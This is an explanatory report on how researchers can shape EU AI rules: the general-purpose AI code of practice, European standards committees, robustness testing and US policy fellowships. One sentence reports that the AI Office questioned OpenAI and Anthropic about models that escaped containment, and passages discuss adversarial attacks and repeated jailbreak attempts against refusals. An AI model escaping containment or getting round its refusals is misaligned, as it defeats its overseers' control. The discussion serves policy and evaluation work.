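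The European Commission says in its FAQ that, for companies that sign the code, it focuses on whether they follow it. Other companies must show by other means that they meet the same legal duties. Lawyers disagree about how much protection signing gives. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* treats signing as creating a presumption of compliance, while Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), by the legal scholar Martin Ebers, says that presumption depends on formal approval by the Commission.

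Unlike most advisers, the chairs of the code's working groups wrote the text themselves, and they could add a good deal to the law. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents, whereas the code requires extensive measures against it. The chairs' power was limited, because the Commission could have written its own rules if the AI Office and the member states had judged the whole code inadequate.

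According to an opinion piece in Euronews, many auditors thought the EU's 2018 code on disinformation had let companies promise the minimum. The Commission later pushed the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair, and the AI Office copied that approach by putting independent experts in charge.

### Three drafts and a final text

The AI Office accepted applications from late July to 25 August 2024. It set up four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and companies' internal risk management. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

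| Stage | Date | Time for written comments | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | July to September 2024 | Several weeks | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | See below |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

The chairs had started work only in October, and they admitted in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they had lacked the time for detailed proposals, so they listed open questions instead. The third draft came out about three weeks late, and the final code missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months.

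The Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process. The first three rounds in the table account for 1,117 submissions, which suggests that the third draft attracted the most.

### What a chair does

People applied to be chairs through the same public call as ordinary participants. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) asked for chairs with expertise in their group's subject, the ability to run a large discussion and combine many comments, and independence, including having no financial interest that could affect it. Applicants sent a CV and declared their interests.

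Seniority helped but wasn't essential. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures while leading the International AI Safety Report. But Anka Reuel, who led the ICML position paper on technical talent, was a vice-chair while a doctoral student at Stanford, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Bommasani was also a vice-chair.

The work was unpaid. The AI Office warned applicants to expect weekly commitments and "intensive working periods" from September 2024 to April 2025, but did not give a number of hours. The work continued until July.

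The best first-hand record of the workload comes from Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* has 34 entries between November 2024 and June 2025, including conference talks, meetings with companies and calls with governments. Twelve were in the six weeks after 16 January, when the chairs were revising the second draft. The list excludes the Commission's own plenary meetings and workshops, and the time Peukert spent writing. A machine-learning professor who runs a laboratory would probably have had to give up a substantial part of a year's research in the same role.

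In return, a chair gets unusual influence over a text that the largest AI companies may follow. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher who chaired the group on risk assessment, told MedUni Vienna (2025) that the safety rules should also form the basis for international agreements. He was making a prediction about rules he had helped write, but other governments could at least copy them.

### What a participant can do

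Joining as a participant was much easier. Researchers had to show expertise in at least one group's subject, for example through publications or a university post. They took part as individuals rather than for their employers, and they didn't need any connection with the EU. They weren't paid either.

Each group had about 300 members. MediaLaws lists four ways members could contribute: answering polls during online meetings, applying to speak, submitting questions through a form and completing a questionnaire on each draft. Only ten preselected people could speak at each meeting, so each group had 30 speaking slots over three meetings, or about one for every ten members.

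*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, draws on interviews with people who attended the meetings. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat. They could vote for each other's questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, though some participants thought the organisers avoided controversial ones.

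Written feedback therefore gave a researcher the best chance of explaining a technical point. Participants could use the form to rate how far they agreed with each part of the draft, answer open questions and attach documents. They could skip whatever didn't interest them, according to the instructions reproduced in the response from The App Association (2024), an industry group. Someone who followed one group and commented on all three drafts probably spent several working days doing so.

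Some researchers also published their comments. In Hyperdimensional's *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, Dean Ball and Miles Brundage praised the questions raised in the first draft but complained that many of its answers were vague or missing. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged that large companies could mostly meet even the most demanding requirements.

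### How discrimination left the list of systemic risks

Companies must test for every risk on the code's list of systemic risks and reduce those risks where necessary. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination on this compulsory list, which it kept separate from a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration".

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for discrimination to be moved to the optional category of risks. The chairs moved it in the third draft, which would require companies to consider discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

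The companies may well have influenced the change, but the chairs gave another reason for it. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the chairs said that a model's developer can't know all its later uses, and that companies that build products on it should answer for any human rights violations. The Act also defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a biased recruitment tool doesn't need a particularly advanced model. The chairs could have reached the same conclusion without hearing from either company.

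Civil society groups and eight current and former members of the European Parliament objected strongly. The final code was a compromise. Fundamental rights stayed off the compulsory list, but companies must also list other risks that their model might pose and consider whether these are systemic. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told IAPP that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, while providers had "obtained important concessions".

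### How external testing became stricter

The rules on outside testing, by contrast, initially became stricter. In the first draft, companies would "enable" independent experts to assess their most capable models "as appropriate". The chairs asked participants when such testing was worthwhile, how much access testers needed and who was qualified to do it. By the third draft, companies would have to obtain an independent external assessment before putting a model on the market, unless they could show that the model was safe enough.

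It is hard to say who deserves credit for including external testing in the code. Two lawyers writing for IAPP (2024) complained that the AI Office's original questionnaire went beyond the code's purpose by raising third-party audits, so the idea was under discussion before anyone commented on a draft. A researcher who supplied evidence on access or testers' qualifications may have influenced those details more than the decision to include external testing.

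AI companies resisted the stricter rule on external evaluation. Ebers argued that it had no basis in the Act, which requires companies to test their models but doesn't say outsiders must do it. The final code kept external evaluation, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that had looked for a qualified evaluator but hadn't found one.

The second exception makes the definition of "qualified" important, and the AI Office asked for more help with it a year later. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited people with experience of testing advanced models to an online workshop on how independent and well qualified external evaluators should be. The call was open from 12 to 21 June, so researchers had nine days to notice it and apply. For someone who runs such tests, a workshop on this one question may be a better use of time than commenting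 on a whole code.

### Did companies or academics have too much influence?

Because the code was mainly addressed to model providers, the AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. It promised to share the minutes with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received any. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, officials told them at that stage that only minor changes were still possible.

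Leading US companies apparently gained a further advantage late in the process through private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, according to Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission. Euronews and Fortune (2025) reported that the US government was also pressing the Commission to weaken or delay the rules.

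Peukert's log records nine meetings with named AI developers, including two with OpenAI, but also five with news, picture, music and scientific publishers. At least on copyright, a well-organised group that wasn't a model provider could get a meeting with a chair. The log doesn't show whether an individual researcher could do the same in the safety groups.

Industry complained of almost the reverse. The two IAPP lawyers called the team of chairs "academically skewed" and said that model providers made up only about 4% of participants. They also noted that, under the Act, the AI Office may invite providers to participate, while everyone else "may support" the process. Google made a similar complaint to the Commission in January 2025. Ebers worried instead that many of the academics had no legal training or experience of writing technical standards, and that no detailed procedural rules governed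 their work.

The Commission didn't answer Corporate Europe Observatory before the investigation appeared. It defended the process in general terms, saying it had chosen the chairs for expertise and independence and had given everyone several chances to comment. In August 2025 it concluded that the code took due account of the needs of those affected. MediaLaws objects that this assessment largely avoids the complaints about procedure.

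Both complaints have some basis. Academics controlled the wording, but companies could refuse to sign, and a voluntary code without signatures would have embarrassed the Commission. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission gave companies more bargaining power than it had to, because it could have formally approved the code without their consent. This power didn't depend on how many people a company had in meetings, so Google could be outnumbered and still influential.

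Critics on both sides shared one concern about the consultants whom the Commission hired to support the drafting. The IAPP lawyers warned against letting consultants screen participants' comments. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that the consultants did review or summarise them, and its investigation found business ties between the consultants and large AI companies. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) describes how the campaigners then prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. A public administration scholar consulted for the investigation said that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Participants also face a practical risk, because the chairs may see a careful technical comment only as a line in somebody else's summary.

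### Who signed, and how the code is used

The Commission named 26 initial signatories to the code on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and TechInformed found no Chinese companies on the list.

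The list of signatories has since shrunk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page names 21 companies that have signed the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only part of it. The page gives no reason for the change. The leading Western developers other than Meta are still listed.

For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That grace period ended in August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, took effect. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But after OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed, the AI Office still questioned them about models that escaped containment.

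Signatories now discuss how to apply the code in a task force that the AI Office chairs. This presumably gives companies a regular say in what the code's vaguer phrases mean. Academics have no equivalent, and their next chance to change the wording may come when the AI Office reviews the code. The office has promised a review at least every two years, so the first would be due by summer 2027.

### The code on labelling AI-generated content

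The Commission used much the same method for a second code, on Article 50 of the Act. That article requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and requires organisations that publish deepfakes to label them. Applications closed on 9 October 2025, and work began in November. There were two working groups, one covering companies that build generative systems and the other covering organisations that use them.

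Independent chairs again wrote the drafts. They could draw on 187 consultation responses for the first draft, published in December (European Commission, 2025). In March they asked for comments on a second draft and announced that the third would be final (European Commission, 2026). Researchers who work on watermarking were clearly suited to the first group, which had to decide what marking techniques could reliably achieve.

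The Commission seems to have made access somewhat more equal this time. It invited all participants and observers to the workshops on technical questions, according to its page on the code. Companies may still have met the chairs privately.

By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, including Meta, according to the European Commission (2026). About half of the roughly 190 that had signed by the end of July were small and recent companies. The labelling duties apply to far more organisations than the rules for general-purpose models do, and even the European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania have signed. The higher total is therefore not evidence that the drafting went better.

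## Writing technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed description of how to make, test or manage something, such as a method for measuring how easily a toy catches fire. Companies follow most standards voluntarily, because customers expect it or because their products have to work with other companies' products. In the EU, following some standards also gives a company firmer legal protection than signing a code of practice does.

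### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The Commission asks one of three recognised European bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a harmonised standard. It then reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. From then on, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Companies can still prove compliance in other ways, but that is usually harder.

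The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, states that the Act's codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity. Lawyers had disagreed about whether they could.

The Commission's request for AI standards covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, but not general-purpose models. A researcher who works on data quality, accuracy or robustness can therefore contribute more to these standards than one who studies only the most advanced language models.

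### From a national committee to the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries in five working groups, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Researchers normally start by joining the AI committee of a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, and that committee can nominate them to a European working group.

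National standards bodies often charge a membership fee, but France exempts public universities and Britain's BSI doesn't charge its committee members. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation *Bias baked in*, which draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards.

| Step | What happens | What one expert can change |
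|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National committees usually propose standards, but for harmonised ones the Commission's request sets the subjects | The scope of a document, within the request |
| Drafting | A working group writes the text by consensus | Definitions, requirements and test methods |
| Public enquiry | Anyone can comment through a national body, usually for 12 weeks | A particular clause, if the comment supplies better wording |
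| Comment resolution | The working group accepts, adapts or rejects comments | Which objections lead to changes |
| Formal vote | National bodies vote on the finished text | The position of one national committee |
| Commission review | Officials compare the standard with the Act and the request | Very little, except by helping to correct faults that officials find |

Drafting offers the most influence. Members of a working group speak for themselves or their employers, not for their countries. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it and so frame the discussion. An academic who arrives with a written test procedure may have a similar advantage.

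An expert who knows how the European Commission will review the text can also spot problems early. The Commission explained its criteria in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. Requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a system complies. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

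Standards usually take three to five years to write, according to CEN-CENELEC slides discussing how to write the AI standards in two. The hours required depend on the role. A researcher who attended a two-hour online meeting every fortnight, and spent another two hours reading and writing comments, would give about 100 hours a year to a single draft. An editor, who maintains the text, would need far more. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that taking part in meetings while consolidating her side's feedback was a full-time job. Another expert, from a nonprofit, waited nine months for access to the documents.

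Confidentiality rules also affect academics. Participants can't share working documents outside the process or reveal who else took part. They assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to use their contributions, but may keep using their own material as long as this doesn't harm the joint work. A researcher could therefore probably publish a test method they had contributed, but not an account of the argument over it.

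### The dispute over quality management

The first AI Act standard to be finished covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and changes a product. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have such procedures. Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, had already published a standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. According to an expert who sat on both the international committee and the European one, JTC 21, large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject.

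Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. They also objected to ISO and IEC's definition of risk, which the expert on both committees said could have let a company weigh risks to people's rights against risks to "opportunity and profit". JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission separately assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17.

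JTC 21 produced its own standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first in support of the Act. This is fairly good evidence that experts can defeat a proposal backed by the largest companies, but they might not have succeeded without the Commission, which had its own objections and would probably have refused to cite the international standard anyway. The dispute also delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

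### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who appeared to be involved. It found 143, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. It also looked at national committees that publish their membership.

| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
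|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people found) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2% |

The JTC 21 figures are only a rough guide, because the committee had more than 200 experts at the time and the campaigners couldn't confirm every membership. The count may overstate the share of consultants, since a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason than a professor to advertise a seat on the committee, though the campaigners saw no reason to expect a bias.

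A newer survey suggests that industry no longer has a majority. A JTC 21 task group sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told the campaigners that industry was still in the majority. The committee may have changed, or the two counts may have classified people differently. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission's summary gives neither a response rate nor a definition of "independents", so the survey doesn't settle whether industry still has a majority.

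Headcounts are also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although delegation heads have to present the position their national committee has agreed.

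Smaller interests hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association, leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that they contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not just AI. These organisations can't vote on the final text, so they have to persuade others during drafting. An academic without a company's backing might benefit from working with one of them.

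### What committee members told Gornet

Mélanie Gornet, then a doctoral student in Paris, studied the committee through fieldwork and interviews with its experts. Gornet (2025) found in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* that experts from large companies tended to work in teams because their employers could afford it. Academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money, and were often frustrated. A professor working alone can't cover all the drafts and meetings that a company's team can divide among its members.

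*Generative AI and international standardization* also observes that full-time standards experts know how to use the complicated procedures, which makes it easier for them to advance their employers' aims. Gornet's interviewees disagreed about whether the procedures were too complex or newcomers just needed time to learn them. They also disagreed about industry's role, which some saw as a source of practical knowledge and others as a threat to the committee's independence.

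The Act's emphasis on fundamental rights confused some technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver good standards quickly. Gornet concluded that the main standard on trustworthy AI might largely repeat existing legal and ethical requirements. An earlier paper from the same project, *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024), reports wide agreement that the field lacked experts and that the committee's work was highly diplomatic and had economic and geopolitical stakes.

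Interviews are good evidence of what the work is like but weaker evidence of who wins arguments in committee, because people remember their defeats selectively and outsiders can't check their accounts against the minutes. The shortage of experts is encouraging for researchers, since even a critical committee member has reason to welcome someone who can write a usable test.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

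In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission wasn't ensuring a transparent and balanced process. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, give the public access to minutes and working documents, and make consultants name their clients. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September.

In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work closely and review the results. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers on the committee. But the Commission described standard-setting as a private activity and said it had no power to interfere with technical content that met the legal requirements. It didn't have information on the experts' affiliations, and it argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

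The Commission also rejected the idea of applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude companies that provide AI. That is a reasonable objection to banning company experts, but a much weaker one to publishing their names and employers, which would exclude nobody.

Part of the dispute was about when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission replied that this applies only once the Official Journal cites a standard. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in a 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court hadn't decided whether the public interest extends to minutes, agendas and lists of participants.

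Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed their work meaningfully and was trying to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to press the bodies to be more transparent and suggested how. The decision supports the Commission's oversight but doesn't rule out undue influence by company experts, which would be hard to judge while their affiliations stay secret.

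### Where the AI Act standards stand in late 2026

By October 2025 the standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the key standards available by the end of 2026. Only experts already active in JTC 21 could join the group. A draft that passed the public enquiry could also skip the formal vote, which made the enquiry more important for everyone outside the group.

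CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was more than three years after the Commission's original request. The Commission's review took only three months, so standards that arrive by the end of 2026 could gain legal force in spring 2027 if their reviews go as smoothly.

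The EU had meanwhile postponed the duties that the standards support. High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU gave late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities, so JTC 21's slowness helped give companies at least another year without these duties.

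A newcomer may be too late to shape the first set of drafts, but the amended law tells the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product laws. People who know both machine learning and a field such as medical imaging would be especially useful in writing these.

### Why robustness is hard to standardise

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, which roughly means that they should keep working despite errors, unexpected inputs or attempts to mislead them. Researchers often measure one part of this by making small changes to a system's inputs:

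**robust accuracy = share of test cases the system gets right under every allowed change**

For an image, an allowed change might alter each pixel's brightness by up to 2%. Nobody can try every allowed change, so testers use an attack, a program that searches for one that causes a mistake. If the attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

Suppose a system correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 medical scans. One laboratory attacks it and finds that it still classifies 700 correctly, so the laboratory reports a robust accuracy of 70%. A second laboratory uses a stronger attack, and the system classifies only 400 correctly. Mathematicians then prove that no allowed change to the scans can make the system misclassify 250 of them. The true robust accuracy is between 25% and 40%, although the first laboratory ran its test correctly.

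In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partly, using attacks designed for weaknesses the original tests had missed.

The Commission's criteria call for tests that are both reproducible and appropriate, but for robustness these two aims conflict. A standard that names one attack gives reproducible results but may soon be out of date. One that requires the strongest known attack stays current, but two laboratories can disagree about which attack that is.

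It is also unclear which changes matter. A hospital may worry less about altered pixels than about a new scanner or different patients. For a program that ranks job applicants, the relevant change might be a reworded CV, and there is no obvious way to measure how small a rewording is.

Committees tend to respond by prescribing a process instead of a result. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, describes JTC 21's standards as focused on procedure and documentation, and suggests that a new benchmarking institute could take up the questions the committee avoids. Gornet proposes writing standards for particular uses, because a rule that must fit every high-risk system can hardly be precise. That would help with robustness, since experts on medical scans could list the changes that actually occur in hospitals, though they would still have to decide how many mistakes are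 acceptable.

Until the science improves, a researcher could propose a clause that standardises what providers report. A provider would list the changes it expected, explain why it chose them, test against at least one attack designed for its own system and publish any proven lower limit next to the attack results. This wouldn't ensure that the system is robust, but it would stop the provider from presenting the 70% as a guarantee.

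### ISO/IEC, IEEE and NIST

Researchers can also work on standards outside the European system, through IEEE (an international association of engineers) or NIST (the US government's standards agency).

| | Who can take part | Cost | Speed | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC | Experts whom national bodies nominate; anyone can comment at the enquiry | Possible membership fee; travel | Usually three to five years | Presumption of conformity after citation in the Official Journal |
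| ISO/IEC | Experts whom national bodies nominate | Possible membership fee; travel | Typically about three years | None by itself, but other bodies and laws can adopt the text |
| IEEE | Individuals can join many working groups directly | Usually free to join a group; voting on the final text requires membership or a fee | About five years for IEEE 7000, on ethics in system design | None by itself |
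| NIST | Anyone can comment on drafts | Free | About 18 months for its AI risk framework | Voluntary, though some laws refer to it |

ISO/IEC standards have the most influence on European ones. About 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's directly adopt international texts, according to a 2023 report by the two bodies cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. More than a third of the documents JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. An expert who improves the international text may therefore avoid having to argue for the same change later in Europe. However, people who attended both committees said that large technology companies dominated the international one even more than JTC 21. The international committee's standards also often contain only recommendations, whereas JTC 21 needs requirements to support a presumption of conformity.

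IEEE is the easiest standards body for an individual to join because no national committee has to approve them. However, a finished IEEE standard may have no effect on regulators unless another body adopts it or a law refers to it.

NIST can work faster because it doesn't need agreement between national delegations. It published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, in January 2023, after workshops and public comments on two drafts. Following NIST's guidance can help a company defend itself under Texas's AI law. But NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, so its texts can change with the government. In July 2025 the White House's AI plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

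NIST also began a "zero drafts" project in 2025, in which it collects ideas from the public, writes a preliminary text and offers it to standards bodies as a starting point. A researcher with a good test but only a few days to spare could submit it to NIST without attending the years of meetings that follow.

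## Fellowships and secondments

Fellowships and secondments usually replace a researcher's job, typically for three months to two years, whereas standards work, consultations and panel seats can be done alongside it. Researchers on these placements work beside the people who write laws or run agencies, and learn which technical questions come up.

There are three designs, and the main difference between them is who decides what the researcher works on.

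| | Placement fellowship | Research fellowship | Secondment or sabbatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | A legislature, an agency or sometimes a think tank | A policy institute | A government body or an institute |
| Who pays | Usually an outside sponsor, sometimes the host | The institute | Usually the home employer, often with a contribution from the host |
| Who directs the work | The host office | The fellow, with a supervisor's guidance | The host on a secondment, the researcher on a sabbatical |
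| What follows | A job search | A job search or a return to research | The old job |

### Placement fellowships in Washington

Three US programmes place technical people in government. TechCongress, a nonprofit, places them in congressional offices and committees. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, also a nonprofit, places them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest and largest programme, which has placed scientists in government since 1973.

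TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* gives the programme's 2027 terms, and America's Future (2026), which advertised the fellowship, gives the early-career stipend. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's call. The AAAS entry rules come from the University of Chicago, and the AAAS stipend comes from *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant* on Grantable, a grants directory.

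| Programme | Length | Annual pay | Citizenship | Entry requirements | Fellows to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, early career | January to October 2027, plus an optional two weeks | $78,000 | US citizens and people eligible for DACA, which protects some immigrants who arrived as children | Two to six years' experience after a first degree, or a recent master's or PhD | 95, including senior fellows |
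| TechCongress, senior | January to December 2027, plus an optional month | Higher than for early-career fellows | As above | At least eight years' experience | See above |
| Horizon | 12 months, with a possible second term; six months for junior fellows | $130,000; $78,000 for junior and at least $190,000 for senior fellows | Depends on the post | A PhD or at least three years' experience for the middle level | More than 100 |
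| AAAS | One year | $99,000 to $129,000 | US citizens | A science doctorate, or a master's in engineering | About 4,000 |

A machine-learning researcher who has just finished a PhD would earn two-thirds more at Horizon than at TechCongress. TechCongress counts years of graduate study as experience, so someone with a five-year PhD and three years as a postdoc qualifies as a senior fellow. For engineers without a doctorate, AAAS is stricter than the table suggests, because its *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) describes the fellows it selects as "highly experienced".

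Horizon also recruited for a faster programme in July 2026. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes full-time work on AI security in the executive branch, with salaries of $170,000 to over $200,000, and from $250,000 for senior people. Applicants had to be US citizens, and Horizon preferred people who already held a security clearance. The programme is for people who can be useful on their first day, so a researcher who has never written a policy memo would be better off with the ordinary fellowship.

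Neither TechCongress's guide nor Horizon's call gives an acceptance rate. Both report how many fellows find a host, which is all of them at TechCongress and nearly all at Horizon, but these figures cover only people who have already won a place, so applicants cannot use them to estimate their odds. Past intakes give a rough idea of the programs' size. AAAS has averaged about 75 fellows a class over its history, while TechCongress has taken about a decade to reach 95 in total.

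The citizenship rules are a serious obstacle in a field with so many foreign-born researchers. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* notes that green-card holders can get some congressional jobs, though with more difficulty, and that many think tanks accept non-citizens.

Europe has fewer such programmes. In Brussels, the Talos Fellowship trains people in EU AI policy and arranges placements of several months, mostly at think tanks. The EU institutions rely more on secondments.

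### From an application form to a Senate committee

Ilona Bodnar, a data scientist who specialises in machine learning, worked at Google, the personal-finance company NerdWallet and a medical AI start-up before joining TechCongress's class of January 2025.

TechCongress applicants now write two essays and a technology policy memo, and send a CV without their name on it. Reviewers don't see applicants' names in the first round. Candidates who get through have a 20-minute interview, then a 45-minute one, and the whole process takes eight to ten weeks. New fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress works and the next three meeting offices that might host them. The fellow and the office largely decide the placement.

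Bodnar joined the minority party's staff on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. According to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, she worked on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Her specialism was machine learning, but committees assign staff to whatever work needs doing. Her profile doesn't connect her with a particular bill or memo, which is normal because staff work in Congress goes out under a member's name.

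TechCongress's *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists duties that include writing legislation, preparing hearings and investigations, and explaining technical issues to members of Congress. TechCongress also tells applicants that fellows rarely get a bill passed. A year is short compared with the life of most bills, so a memo or a hearing question is a more realistic goal.

If a company claims in written testimony for a hearing that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with attacks on power stations, a fellow might point out in a memo that attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a wording that works once often works again. The company may also close the account long before the hundredth try. The fellow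 should therefore present the figure as an illustration and suggest asking how many attempts one user can make before the company notices.

Any machine-learning researcher could do that calculation, but few see the testimony the evening before the hearing, and even fewer have a senator who will read their memo.

Hosts don't always look for technical depth in fellows. Charlie Mlcek, an economics graduate, told Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* about returning to Capitol Hill in 2025 as a Horizon fellow with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and about being the first person to win the congressional fellowship straight from an undergraduate degree. A committee may find familiarity with Congress more useful than knowing how to train a model. Under Horizon's 2027 rules, junior fellows can go only to think tanks, so this path would be difficult to repeat.

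Agencies can offer work that is closer to research. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* mentions a data scientist whom Horizon placed at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. The fellow studied whether those controls could reduce risks from combining AI and biology, and was then offered further work in government. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists the standards agency NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State among the programme's agencies for 2026–27, so researchers can choose a technical host through that programme too.

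### Research fellowships

Fellows at a policy institute keep more control over their subject. Participants in GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* spent three months on a research project they had chosen, with guidance from an expert. They also met people who work on AI policy in Washington, which for many is probably the main reason to go.

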